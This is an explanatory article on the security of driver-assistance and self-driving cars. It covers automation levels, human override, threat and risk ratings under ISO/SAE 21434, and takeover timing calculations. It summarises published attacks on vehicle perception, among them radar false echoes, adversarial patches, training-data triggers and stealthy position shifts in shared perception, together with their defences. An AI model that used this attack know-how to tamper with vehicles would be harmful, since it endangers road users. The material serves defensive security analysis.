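# Security of driver-assistance and self-driving systems: attacks, defences and the role of human override

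## How automated driving works and who can take over

Driver-assistance and automated driving systems use sensors, software and motors to steer a car, control its speed, or both. A person must supervise driver assistance at all times. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, within stated conditions such as a particular city or a certain kind of highway. Both rely on machine-learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from statistical fitting to large collections of examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. These models make errors on their own, and people can also deceive them or tamper with the machinery around them. The safeguard usually cited is human override, an action by a person that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing. How well it works depends on the car's design and on who, if anyone, is in a position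 to take control.

### From camera frame to brakes

A car doing 50 mph on a highway comes up behind a truck doing 30. A camera behind the car's windscreen takes many pictures a second. Each picture is a grid of colour values, with no label marking the truck. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for two European Union bodies, describes how the software then perceives and interprets the surroundings, plans a trajectory, and acts on the vehicle's controls.

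Perception software uses camera images to detect objects, such as a truck 60 metres ahead in the same lane, and to locate the lane lines. Many cars also use radar, and some use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A prediction step then estimates where the truck will be over the next few seconds, and a planning step picks a path and a speed. Control software converts the plan into commands, typically a steering angle and an acceleration. These travel over the CAN bus, a network shared by the car's control units, to the actuators, which are the motors and valves that turn the wheels and press the brake pads. By then another camera frame has arrived, and the process repeats.

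Each step computes from the output of the step before it and usually has no separate view of the road. If perception puts the truck at 75 metres when it is really at 60, a flawless planner will still brake late. (Every hand-over in the chain is also somewhere an attacker might insert false data.)

A modular design has separate units for perception, prediction and planning. An end-to-end model instead goes from camera images to a path in one learned step. A well-studied example is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners can add to an existing car. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* that openpilot supports more than 300 vehicle models and has over 10,000 users, who have driven more than 100 million miles with it.

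The term "end-to-end" can be slightly misleading for openpilot, because its learned model does not control the motors directly. The model's outputs include the distance to the vehicle ahead and a desired curvature (one divided by the turning radius), which conventional code turns into commands. A small device at the CAN interface then blocks any command outside a fixed range. In the version of this check that Chen and colleagues reproduced, the limits are 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking.

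A check like this limits how violent an error can be. It doesn't test whether a command is right, so a gentle braking command that comes two seconds late still passes. The limit also lengthens the stopping distance, because at 3.5 m/s² a car needs about 71 metres to stop from 50 mph. A modular design produces intermediate results, such as a list of objects or a set of predicted paths, that engineers can inspect and cross-check. An end-to-end model produces fewer of them, but it doesn't force everything into categories chosen in advance.

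### The assistance functions

Driver assistance has two core functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Both run for minutes or hours at a time.

Collision warning and automatic emergency braking work differently, because they stay in the background until a crash looks likely. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, defines the warning as an audio-visual alert to the driver and the braking as something the vehicle applies by itself, in both cases in response to a likely collision. The standard trigger is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed:

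$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{\text{closing}}}$$

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the warning sounds when the time to collision drops below the driver's assumed reaction time plus the time the driver would need to brake to a stop. If the driver does nothing, the system brakes in stages. It applies 90% braking once the time to collision falls below $v/3.8$, 95% below $v/5.8$ and full braking below $v/9.8$, where $v$ is the car's own speed in metres per second.

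For the car and truck above, the closing speed is 20 mph, or about 8.9 m/s. At a gap of 60 metres, the time to collision is 6.7 seconds. The three thresholds are roughly 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 seconds, which correspond to gaps of about 53, 34 and 20 metres.

All of this depends on $d$, which comes from a sensor. If the perception model overstates the gap by 15 metres, braking starts at 38 metres instead of 53, which still leaves room in this mild case. If the model misses the truck entirely, there is no distance to divide, and neither the warning nor the braking happens. It therefore matters a great deal whether emergency braking has its own sensor. Chen and colleagues note that some cars give it one, others feed it from the same model as the cruise control, and some disable it when driver assistance is active.

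### Who must act when the automation errs

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation features into levels from 0 to 5 by the role they leave to the human. The most useful distinction between the levels is who has to act when something goes wrong.

Emergency braking and collision warning don't count as driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places a car with only these functions at Level 0, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's job. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control on its own. At Level 2 it controls both, as with openpilot. At both levels the driver must notice and correct the system's errors, whether or not the system prompts them. In its one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*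 (2022), SAE International tells users that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

Regulators use the same division. UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, treats the systems under its Regulation 171 as Level 2, meaning that they support a driver who must supervise them. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a wider set of permitted functions, nicknamed "Level 2++", which the European road-safety group ETSC considers risky (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). A proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars withhold the reminder to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, though the driver would still have to catch the system's mistakes. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, argues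 that safety at this level depends on whether the supervising driver can intervene effectively. He adds that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems.

At Level 3, the system drives, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, the automation's signal that the human must resume driving. SAE International's usual example is a traffic-jam feature that drives in dense highway traffic and asks the person to take over when it reaches a crash scene. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must also react to evident breakdowns, such as a burst tyre pulling the car sideways, even without a request. SAE compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been watching it. Level 3 cars seem to be scarce. Safe Self Drive's unsigned guide,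 *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), describes the level as stalling for consumers, though that is thin evidence.

At Level 4, the system must bring itself to safety without human help, within its stated conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are the established example. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab is another, and its occupants have no controls with which to take over. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The agency opened an audit of the car's certification the same day. Public rides reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The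 Texas register of driverless vehicles held 773 Cybercabs on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Amazon's Zoox also has a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and US regulators plan to let it deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). A Level 5 system would drive itself on any road and in any conditions a human could handle, but nobody has deployed one.

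An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. Tesla, for example, also runs test versions of the Cybercab with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the model's crashes. A level also describes the role the designers intended for the person, so SAE still counts someone who ignores the road while using a Level 1 feature as the driver.

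In September 2026 SAE revised its short descriptions of the levels, and the new wording is close to a direct answer to the question of who must act. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), Level 2 needs "continual driver supervision", Level 3 needs human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and Level 4 does not need it to mitigate risk. (SAE warns that these are descriptions and not the definitions.)

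The automation levels settle who is responsible for an error only if a person or system has noticed it, and this gap matters for security. Suppose the perception model is wrong and nothing in the car detects it. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch the error. At Level 3, there is no alert or evident malfunction, so the person has no duty to act until the car visibly misbehaves. At Level 4, the system's own fallback starts when a component fails or the car leaves its stated conditions, so an undetected mistake doesn't trigger it.

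### Attack, fault or plain mistake

If a car does not slow for a truck, the cause may be an attack, a random fault or an ordinary model error. In an attack, someone causes the wrong output on purpose, perhaps with an adversarial patch, which is a printed or projected pattern designed to make a vision model err. A random fault might be a corroded connector or a flipped bit in a memory chip. In an ordinary model error, every part works as built, but the model makes a mistake, either because the scene is unlike its training examples or because it is wrong some fraction of the time. Engineers handle these under separate standards: ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for performance limits without a malfunction.

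Drivers usually cannot tell a fault from a design limit or an attack, because in each case they may see only that the car keeps approaching a truck. Faults are the most likely to trigger a warning, since a car can test its own parts. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera breaks, the car displays a malfunction message and the steering feature disengages. But SAE's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses in driver assistance caused by design limits. A self-test does not detect these lapses, or the effect of a well-made adversarial patch, because no part has broken. Both cause silent failures, meaning the system does not alert the driver.

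To study the effects of patches, Chen and colleagues altered the model's output directly instead of placing patches in the simulated scene. For instance, they shifted the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 or 15 metres, in line with the errors that earlier work had measured for real patches. This technique, called fault injection, deliberately inserts errors into a system to observe the effects. It can stand in for real patches because the downstream software receives the same wrong number whatever the cause.

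In October 2025, a Changan car with driver assistance on failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in China, and the collision killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, and the official investigation named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. Nothing in that account suggests an attack, but a driver who looked up in the last second could not have known whether there was one, and would have needed to brake or steer in either case.

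A driver's chances of taking over safely depend partly on whether the failure is a random fault or an attack, because random faults occur at arbitrary moments, whereas an attacker can choose to strike at a bend or a blind crest. Dede and colleagues describe attackers who aim for patterns that human supervisors won't notice, though they concede that this is hard.

### Forms of override

The most direct way to override the automation is to steer or brake by hand or foot. Other forms of override control the car's motion less directly, and several are requests that the automation carries out.

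| Form of override | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel or pedal input | Yes, at the driver's own initiative | Yes | Only if the car has controls and its design allows it |
| Response to a takeover request | No: the driver must act unprompted | Yes, this defines the level | Not needed, though a car with controls may invite a passenger to drive |
| Passenger's stop button | Not applicable | Not applicable | Common in robotaxis |
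| Remote assistance | No | Not with a person ready in the driver's seat | Yes |
| Remote driving | Narrow cases, such as parking by key fob | Possible | Possible |

SAE International explicitly permits designers to prevent users from taking control at Levels 4 and 5, on the grounds that this can reduce crash risk. A passenger who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel may well make things worse. China's new mandatory standard, which takes effect in July 2027, also distinguishes between Levels 3 and 4. City News Service reports that it requires driver override at Level 3 and makes driver intervention optional at Level 4.

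A stop button lets a passenger request a stop, but the automated system still has to find a place to stop and drive there, using the same cameras and models as before.

Remote assistance is advice or permission that a distant worker sends to a vehicle that still drives itself. In one of SAE's examples, a robotaxi stops before an object that seems too large to drive over, a worker looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The job is now common enough that the industry consortium AVSC (2026) published training guidance for it in August. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person controls steering and speed directly and can overrule the automation, for example to bring a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard.

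Remote assistance, by definition, starts when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. This is a limitation, because the vehicle usually has to detect the problem before anyone is looking. The remote worker then sees the road through the vehicle's own sensors.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must bring the vehicle to this state. At Level 3, the person who answers the takeover request must do so, and if nobody answers, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. At Levels 4 and 5, the automated driving system must be able to reach this state without human help.

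A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous, and SAE accepts a wide range of outcomes under it. The car can pull onto the shoulder or stop in its current lane, though stopping in lane on a fast highway is not obviously minimal risk. Both require working brakes, and reaching the shoulder also requires a roughly correct picture of what is alongside the car. An attack or a fault may have disabled the brakes or corrupted that picture.

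## Threat analysis: where an attack or fault can enter

False data and false commands can enter a car through its sensors, radios, software updates and parts from suppliers. For a robotaxi, they can also enter through the office where its remote staff work. Security engineers call the full set of entry points the attack surface. The table below lists ten of them.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What it can change | One car or many | Would an occupant notice? |
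|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Line of sight or radio range, no contact with the car | Which objects the car detects, and at what distance | One car, or every car that passes a fixed spot | Usually only from how the car behaves |
| Training data and model weights | The development systems of the maker or a supplier | How the model responds, perhaps only to a chosen trigger | Every car that runs the model | No, until the trigger appears |
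| In-vehicle network | A device on the diagnostic port or wiring, or a control unit already under the attacker's control | Commands to brakes and steering, readings on displays | One car | A sudden swerve, yes; a slightly wrong reading, no |
| Cellular unit and maker's servers | A flaw in the unit, or a server login | Remote functions such as unlocking, sometimes a route to the in-vehicle network | One car through the unit, a fleet through the server | Rarely |
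| Software updates | The maker's signing keys, or a way past the car's check on updates | Any software the update replaces | Usually a fleet | No, it resembles a normal update |
| Maps and satellite positioning | The map provider's systems, or a transmitter nearby | Estimated position, lane layout, speed limits | Many cars through the map, nearby cars through the transmitter | Sometimes, if the screen shows the wrong road |
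| Messages from other vehicles | A participating vehicle within range | Objects in the car's picture of the road | Every receiver in range | A driver may see that the road is clear |
| Cabin devices | A paired phone, a USB port or a seat in the car | Screens and audio, sometimes a route onward | One car | Often, if a screen misbehaves |
| Remote assistance links | The connection, the worker's console or the worker | Permission to proceed, or the video the worker sees | One car through its link, many through the console | An odd stop or start without explanation |
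| Suppliers | A part, code library or model before assembly | Whatever that component does | Every car with the component, possibly across brands | No |

Faults enter at the same points, for example through a cracked lens, an out-of-date map or a badly tested update.

How far an attacker can get from one row to the next depends on the car's wiring. Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2024) report in *Autonomous Vehicle Security* that a basic car has 30 or more control units and a luxury car up to 100. They describe a Jeep Cherokee layout in which the head unit, the computer behind the touchscreen, is linked to the network that carries brake and engine messages. A Lexus layout has a central gateway between its networks that can filter the messages passing through. A flaw in the Bluetooth software might therefore give an attacker a route to the brakes in one car but be only a nuisance in another.

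Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide attacks on the camera and its models into attacks on the data, the model and the input. An attacker can poison the training examples, copy a model to study it, or alter the scene in front of the lens. Only the last of these happens on the road. Carmakers also buy models trained by other companies. Dede and colleagues recommend repeating security checks throughout a model's life because retraining and updates can change its behaviour.

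In the "one car or many" column, an attack that requires physical access to the hardware can still count as "many". The attacker can buy a spare control unit from a breaker's yard and study it for as long as they like. If every car of that type shares a secret key, the key from the spare unit works on all of them. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines ten published attacks on car components. In eight, the attackers obtained firmware or a secret common to many units, or defeated a check that the unit's other protections depended on.

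### From a map to a risk rating

A carmaker cannot close every entry point on such a list, so it needs to rank them. ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, sets out a procedure for this called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment before a new vehicle type can be approved.

The analyst first picks an asset, which is anything of value in the system, and the property to protect: confidentiality, integrity or availability. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if that property is lost. A threat scenario gives the cause of the loss, and an attack path is the series of deliberate actions that leads to it. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) work through the standard's own example, a headlamp system, in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. The asset is the message that requests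 light. In the damage scenario, the lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree. The threat scenario is a forged message, and the attack path starts at the car's Bluetooth connection and runs through several control units.

The company then rates impact from negligible to severe, with separate ratings for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm. It also rates feasibility from very low to high. A matrix combines these ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, though companies can use their own formula instead, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains. Finally, the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

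Feasibility is the hard part. The standard offers three example methods and prescribes none. The simplest looks only at distance, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical contact rates very low. The most detailed adds up points for the effort required, on a scale that Breier and Hou reproduce:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
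| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

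### A falsified distance, step by step

The Level 2 car from the previous section is on a highway at 50 mph with a truck ahead, but this time the truck has broken down and is stopped in the lane.

**Asset.** The distance to the vehicle ahead, as the cruise control receives it. The property to protect is integrity.

**Damage scenarios.** If the reported distance is too long, the car brakes late or not at all and hits the truck. If it is too short, the car brakes hard on an open road and the vehicle behind may run into it. Each scenario gets its own risk value.

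**Threat scenario.** Someone falsifies the distance, so the cruise control acts on a wrong number.

**Attack paths.** A transmitter in a nearby car can send false echoes to the radar. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a 2014 test in which false echoes made an object 121 metres away appear to be 15 metres away. A device hidden in the in-vehicle network can also change the distance message on its way to the cruise control. A third path would be an adversarial patch on the truck.

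**Impact.** Hitting a stationary truck at 50 mph can kill, so the safety impact is severe. The analyst takes this rating from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, which has a separate controllability rating for whether people can avert the harm. The carmaker's safety engineers have probably already listed late braking as a hazard. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes how safety engineers can cross-check their hazards against the security team's damage scenarios. For the hard-braking scenario, "major" seems a reasonable assumption.

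**Feasibility.** The points below are illustrative assumptions, in the order of the factors above.

| Path | Assumed attacker | Points | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False radar echoes | The first person to develop the method | 17 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 31 | Very low |
| False radar echoes | A follower with a published method | 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 12 | High |
| Device on the in-vehicle network | A follower who needs time alone with the car | 1 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 0 | 14 | Medium |

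**Risk value.** When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. If the analyst assumes a follower, that is the radar path, and the collision scenario, with severe impact and high feasibility, gets a risk value of 5. The hard-braking scenario gets a 4. If the analyst instead assumes the first attacker and considers only the radar path, the collision scenario drops to 2, even though the car and radar are the same.

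Breier and Hou argue for basing the rating on the follower, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade and attack methods get published in that time. They developed this rule for attacks on chips and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation. Applying the rule to spoofing is therefore an analogy, but the reasoning seems to carry over.

**Treatment.** The company could avoid the risk by dropping the function, or share it with the radar's supplier by contract. More likely, it would reduce the risk by comparing the radar's measurements with the camera's estimates. This check is harder to defeat because the attacker has to deceive two different sensors at once. Checking only that the radar's distance and closing speed agree would not be enough. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) reports false measurements in which the two matched and obeyed the physics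 of vehicle motion. After the company adds the camera comparison, the analyst rates the path again.

The company could also retain the risk on the ground that the driver will see the truck and brake, since the driver of a Level 2 car is already responsible for supervising it. The standard allows this if the company records the reasoning as a claim, but recording a claim about human reaction time does not verify it. For hardware, Breier and Hou propose giving no credit for a protection until evidence supports it, and the same rule could reasonably apply to the driver.

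### Messages between vehicles

In shared perception, also called collaborative perception, cars and roadside units pool what they detect, so a car can learn about a cyclist hidden from its own camera by a bus. They exchange messages by direct short-range radio or cellular technology. According to the survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), an attacker can jam these messages or flood the network with fake participants, and one compromised participant can affect several vehicles at once.

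Some systems share raw sensor data, which takes a lot of bandwidth. Others share finished results, such as a box around each detected car. Most current research uses a middle option, in which each car sends a feature map, a grid of numbers that its model has computed from the sensor data. The receiving car merges these grids with its own and then detects objects in the combined result.

The weak point is trust in the sender, because a digital signature can show that a message came from a registered car, but that car can still send false data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, succeeded with over 86% of such attacks in simulated scenarios, causing hard braking or raising the risk of a collision. Their defence, in which honest cars cross-check one another, detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

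Cross-checks are good at detecting large changes, such as an invented or erased car. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) therefore describes a smaller change, in which the attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by at most half a metre per frame over a few consecutive frames. The victim's tracking software follows the shifted positions and ends up about 1.4 metres off. Its prediction software then extends the false sideways movement into the future, where the error typically grows to 3 to 5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. As a result, a car that is driving straight ahead appears about to cut in.

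They tested this in a driving simulator program, with the victim's software braking and accelerating in response to the corrupted data:

- Pushing a neighbouring car into the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. On average the victim lost 52% of its speed within a second.
- Pushing a stopped car out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The time to collision at braking fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5, and to 0.1 in the worst case.

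The 2023 defence caught only 5 to 13% of these small-shift attacks on recorded driving scenes. Defences that compare whole feature maps did no better, because the attack alters only around 50 of a map's roughly 140,000 positions and averaging hides the change. The researchers' own defence looks separately at each object near the car's planned path and compares what the different cars contributed at that spot. This works because the attacker has to exaggerate its contribution to outweigh those of the honest cars. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defence detected 58 to 84% of the attacks in simulated recordings and about half in real-world recordings. It detected all 22 attacks in the driving simulations.

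The evidence comes from 22 runs in one simulated town, at around 22 km/h, with academic models and an attacker who knows the perception model. The attack also needs a suitable car close to the victim, and commercial systems may have unpublished protections. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a car's own view of a nearby object will correct a false report about it. The stopped car was close by and partly in the victim's lane. The simulation had no driver, but an attentive driver would probably have seen the stopped car.

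### What changes when nobody is driving

Taking the driver out removes some targets. A forged warning on the instrument panel, or a false speed reading, matters because a person acts on it. A driver-monitoring camera is worth deceiving only if somebody is supposed to be watching the road. In a robotaxi neither has much value to an attacker. (Level 3 is a special case, because an attacker who suppresses the takeover request has disabled the handover.)

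Robotaxis also have no private owners. Breier and Hou count owners among the possible attackers because some tamper with their own cars, for instance to defeat a speed limiter or disable a safety monitor. A fleet operator has less reason to do that, but a robotaxi leaves strangers alone in the cabin many times a day, which makes any exposed port or wireless pairing more of a concern.

The remote assistance link, which is absent at Level 2, grows most as an entry point in driverless cars. A remote worker uses it to decide whether an unclear situation is safe, which is a small but important part of the driver's work. An attacker who alters the video can lead an honest worker to give the wrong answer, for example by making a rock on the road look like an empty bag. An attacker can also bypass the worker by forging the reply, or might call the worker and get the same result by pretending to be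 a supervisor. Blocking the link is a cruder attack, but it can fill a junction with cars waiting for an answer.

A false "proceed" can do only limited damage because it does not switch off obstacle detection or emergency braking, although it does remove the precaution of stopping to request guidance. The damage from an attack on remote driving is not limited in this way.

The fleet's servers become more important for a similar reason. A privately owned car also has a cellular connection and receives updates, but its driver chooses the destination and can refuse to set off. A robotaxi gets its trips, and often its maps and instructions, from the operator's servers. An attacker with one stolen login could therefore reach hundreds of vehicles whose passengers have at most a stop button. Under the rating method, this raises the impact, and the attacker needs no physical access to a car.

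### Expert judgement and missing frequencies

Much of the risk value is expert judgement rather than measurement. Breier and Hou describe an attack in which a short electromagnetic pulse makes a chip skip its check on whether an update is genuine, and its feasibility spans all four ratings depending on the attacker's circumstances. For the first attacker, with unlimited access, the points add up to 27, or very low feasibility. For a later attacker repeating the attack, they total 11 on the attacker's own car, 15 in a workshop and 21 for a stranger who must remove and replace the unit unnoticed.

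The simpler methods avoid this spread by ignoring the details. One of them uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws, which multiplies four factors. For an attack that needs physical access, the result can never exceed

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.556 \approx 0.91$$

and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An unlocked test port and a hardened security chip get the same score. In Breier and Hou's sample design, all seven physical paths came out at a risk of 1 or 2. A company that acts only on risks of 3 and above would have left open a port that exposed a secret shared by every car of the type.

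Breier and Hou have not measured whether two teams using their method would give the same car the same rating, but they cite industry critics who found that analysts understand the "window of opportunity" very differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, blame inconsistent results on bias, subjective assumptions and missed details. They built a tool that drafts the analysis with large language models. In four car projects, it identified 11 attack paths that penetration testers then confirmed, and it proposed unconventional attacks that human experts had overlooked. The comparison comes from the tool's developers, but the confirmed paths suggest that lists made by hand have gaps.

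The tool has since produced more than 8,200 attack trees, which are diagrams of possible attack paths, but these can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen. Feasibility measures the effort an attack takes, not how many people want to make one. Engineers can estimate how often a connector corrodes by counting failures across many cars, but an attacker chooses whether and when to act, and may start the week after someone publishes a method. The ten attacks that Breier and Hou reviewed don't show how common attacks are either, because they picked them by hand and all ten had succeeded. Failed attempts rarely appear in the literature, and a driver who brakes in time may mistake a successful attack for a glitch.

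## Timing analysis: when a driver can still correct an error

A carmaker that relies on the driver to catch an error assumes that the driver will have enough time, and a short calculation can test this. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, describe an attack on openpilot as a timeline. The same timeline works equally well for faults.

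| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing time, $t_n$ | The attack or fault begins | A driver could perceive a sign of it, such as an alarm, a lurch or a drift |
| Reaction time, $t_r$ | That sign appears | The driver first steers or brakes to correct it |
| Correction time, $t_c$ | The driver first steers or brakes | The car is out of danger |
| Time to hazard, $T_h$ | The attack or fault begins | The car reaches a dangerous state |

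The driver prevents the hazard if

$$t_n + t_r + t_c < T_h$$

A driver can therefore fail by acting too late, or by acting in time but needing longer to correct the error than the car has left before it reaches a dangerous state. Besides crashes, Zhou and colleagues count leaving the lane, following too closely and stopping on an open road as dangerous states. They use an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds from earlier literature, though real drivers vary a lot.

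### Drifting out of the lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Suppose a steering error pushes it sideways with a constant acceleration $a$. It covers a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so it reaches the lane edge after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{1.8}{a}}$$

seconds. At 1 m/s², roughly what passengers feel in a bend of 500-metre radius at 50 mph, that is 1.34 seconds. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds merely to begin acting is in time only if the acceleration is below $1.8/2.5^2$, or about 0.29 m/s².

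Even that limit is too high, because it sets the noticing and correction times to zero. After 2.5 seconds of sideways acceleration at 0.29 m/s², the car is moving sideways at 0.72 m/s, and it will drift another 9 centimetres before a driver steering back at 3 m/s² can stop that motion. Allowing for this extra drift lowers the limit to about 0.26 m/s².

This formula squares the time, so small differences between drivers matter a great deal. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road-safety regulator, cites a study in which disengaged drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a lane-departure warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to turn their attention back to the road.

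| Time from the start of the error until the driver acts | Largest sideways acceleration that still leaves the car in its lane at that moment |
|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 3.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 0.29 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 0.15 m/s² |
| 10 s | 0.018 m/s² |

The 0.7-second figure depends on the driver getting a warning. It measures only the time to the first movement of the steering wheel, and cars in that study still crossed the line by up to about a metre.

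Slow drifts give the driver more time to react but are harder to notice. At 0.1 m/s², the car takes 4.2 seconds to reach the edge, but it moves only 20 centimetres in the first two seconds, which looks much like ordinary wandering. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, openpilot crossed lane lines even without an attack, so a driver used to this behaviour might reasonably wait before treating a drift as a fault.

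### Braking for a truck

For braking it is easier to compare distances, because braking itself postpones the collision, and adding the full braking time to the left-hand side would make the condition too strict. With closing speed $v$, gap $d$ and the driver's braking rate $b$, the driver avoids a collision if

$$v(t_n + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2b} < d$$

In the earlier case, a car at 50 mph is 60 metres behind a truck doing 30 mph. If the perception model stops detecting the truck, the car keeps its speed and closes the gap at 8.9 m/s. If the driver can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing to the truck's speed uses up 5.7 metres of the gap. The driver therefore has 6.1 seconds to start braking. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver has 3.6 seconds to notice the error.

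Drivers also need time to press the brake pedal. In Zhou and colleagues' driver model, braking reaches half force after 1.2 seconds and about 95% after 1.5. That delay reduces the time to notice the error to about 2.4 seconds, which is still ample for a driver watching the road.

A stationary truck leaves the driver much less time. The driver can see it from far away, but the only sign that the car has missed it is that the car fails to slow down. At 50 mph and openpilot's braking limit, the automation has to start braking about 71 metres from the truck, so a driver who trusts it may not notice the error before then. Hard braking from the same speed takes about 36 metres, which leaves the driver 1.6 seconds to notice the error and start braking. A driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds starts braking 15 metres from the truck and hits it at about 38 mph.

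A driver could avoid this by braking before the car would normally brake, but would then override the automation at every stationary vehicle, including those it had detected correctly.

### Limits meant to preserve time

Designers can lengthen the time to hazard by restricting what the automation can command. Openpilot limits acceleration and braking, and Zhou and colleagues list two further design rules for its steering. A wrong steering command should take about one second to move the car significantly off its path, for example over a lane line. The driver should be able to override the steering with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque. At the rim of a typical steering wheel, 3 newton-metres is a push of about 16 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.6-kilogram bag.

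Comma.ai's current documentation, *Safety*, puts the sideways limit slightly differently. At maximum steering, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. That corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s², so a car with 0.9 metres to spare leaves its lane in about 0.85 seconds. After 2.5 seconds it would have moved nearly 8 metres sideways, or two lanes. The limit may leave enough time to react for a driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but probably not for other drivers. Comma.ai's *Limitations* page warns that unexpected steering may occur and tells drivers to keep control of the wheel at all times.

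The company derives the limit from international standards. The summary of the lane-keeping standard in iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems* gives example values of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which that acceleration builds up. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² from the start leaves its lane in 0.77 seconds. The jerk limit extends this to about 1.06 seconds, which gives the driver more time to respond.

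Tighter limits would give the driver more time but would also stop the car from following some bends. At 50 mph, the tightest bend a car can follow with lateral acceleration limited to 3 m/s² has a radius of about 170 metres. Halving the limit would double that radius, and the driver would have to take over the steering on many more bends.

The device at openpilot's CAN interface also enforces the steering limits, so none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, according to Comma.ai's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the device does not protect against commands that an attacker inserts after the check, and their simulated attacks mostly succeeded while staying within the limits.

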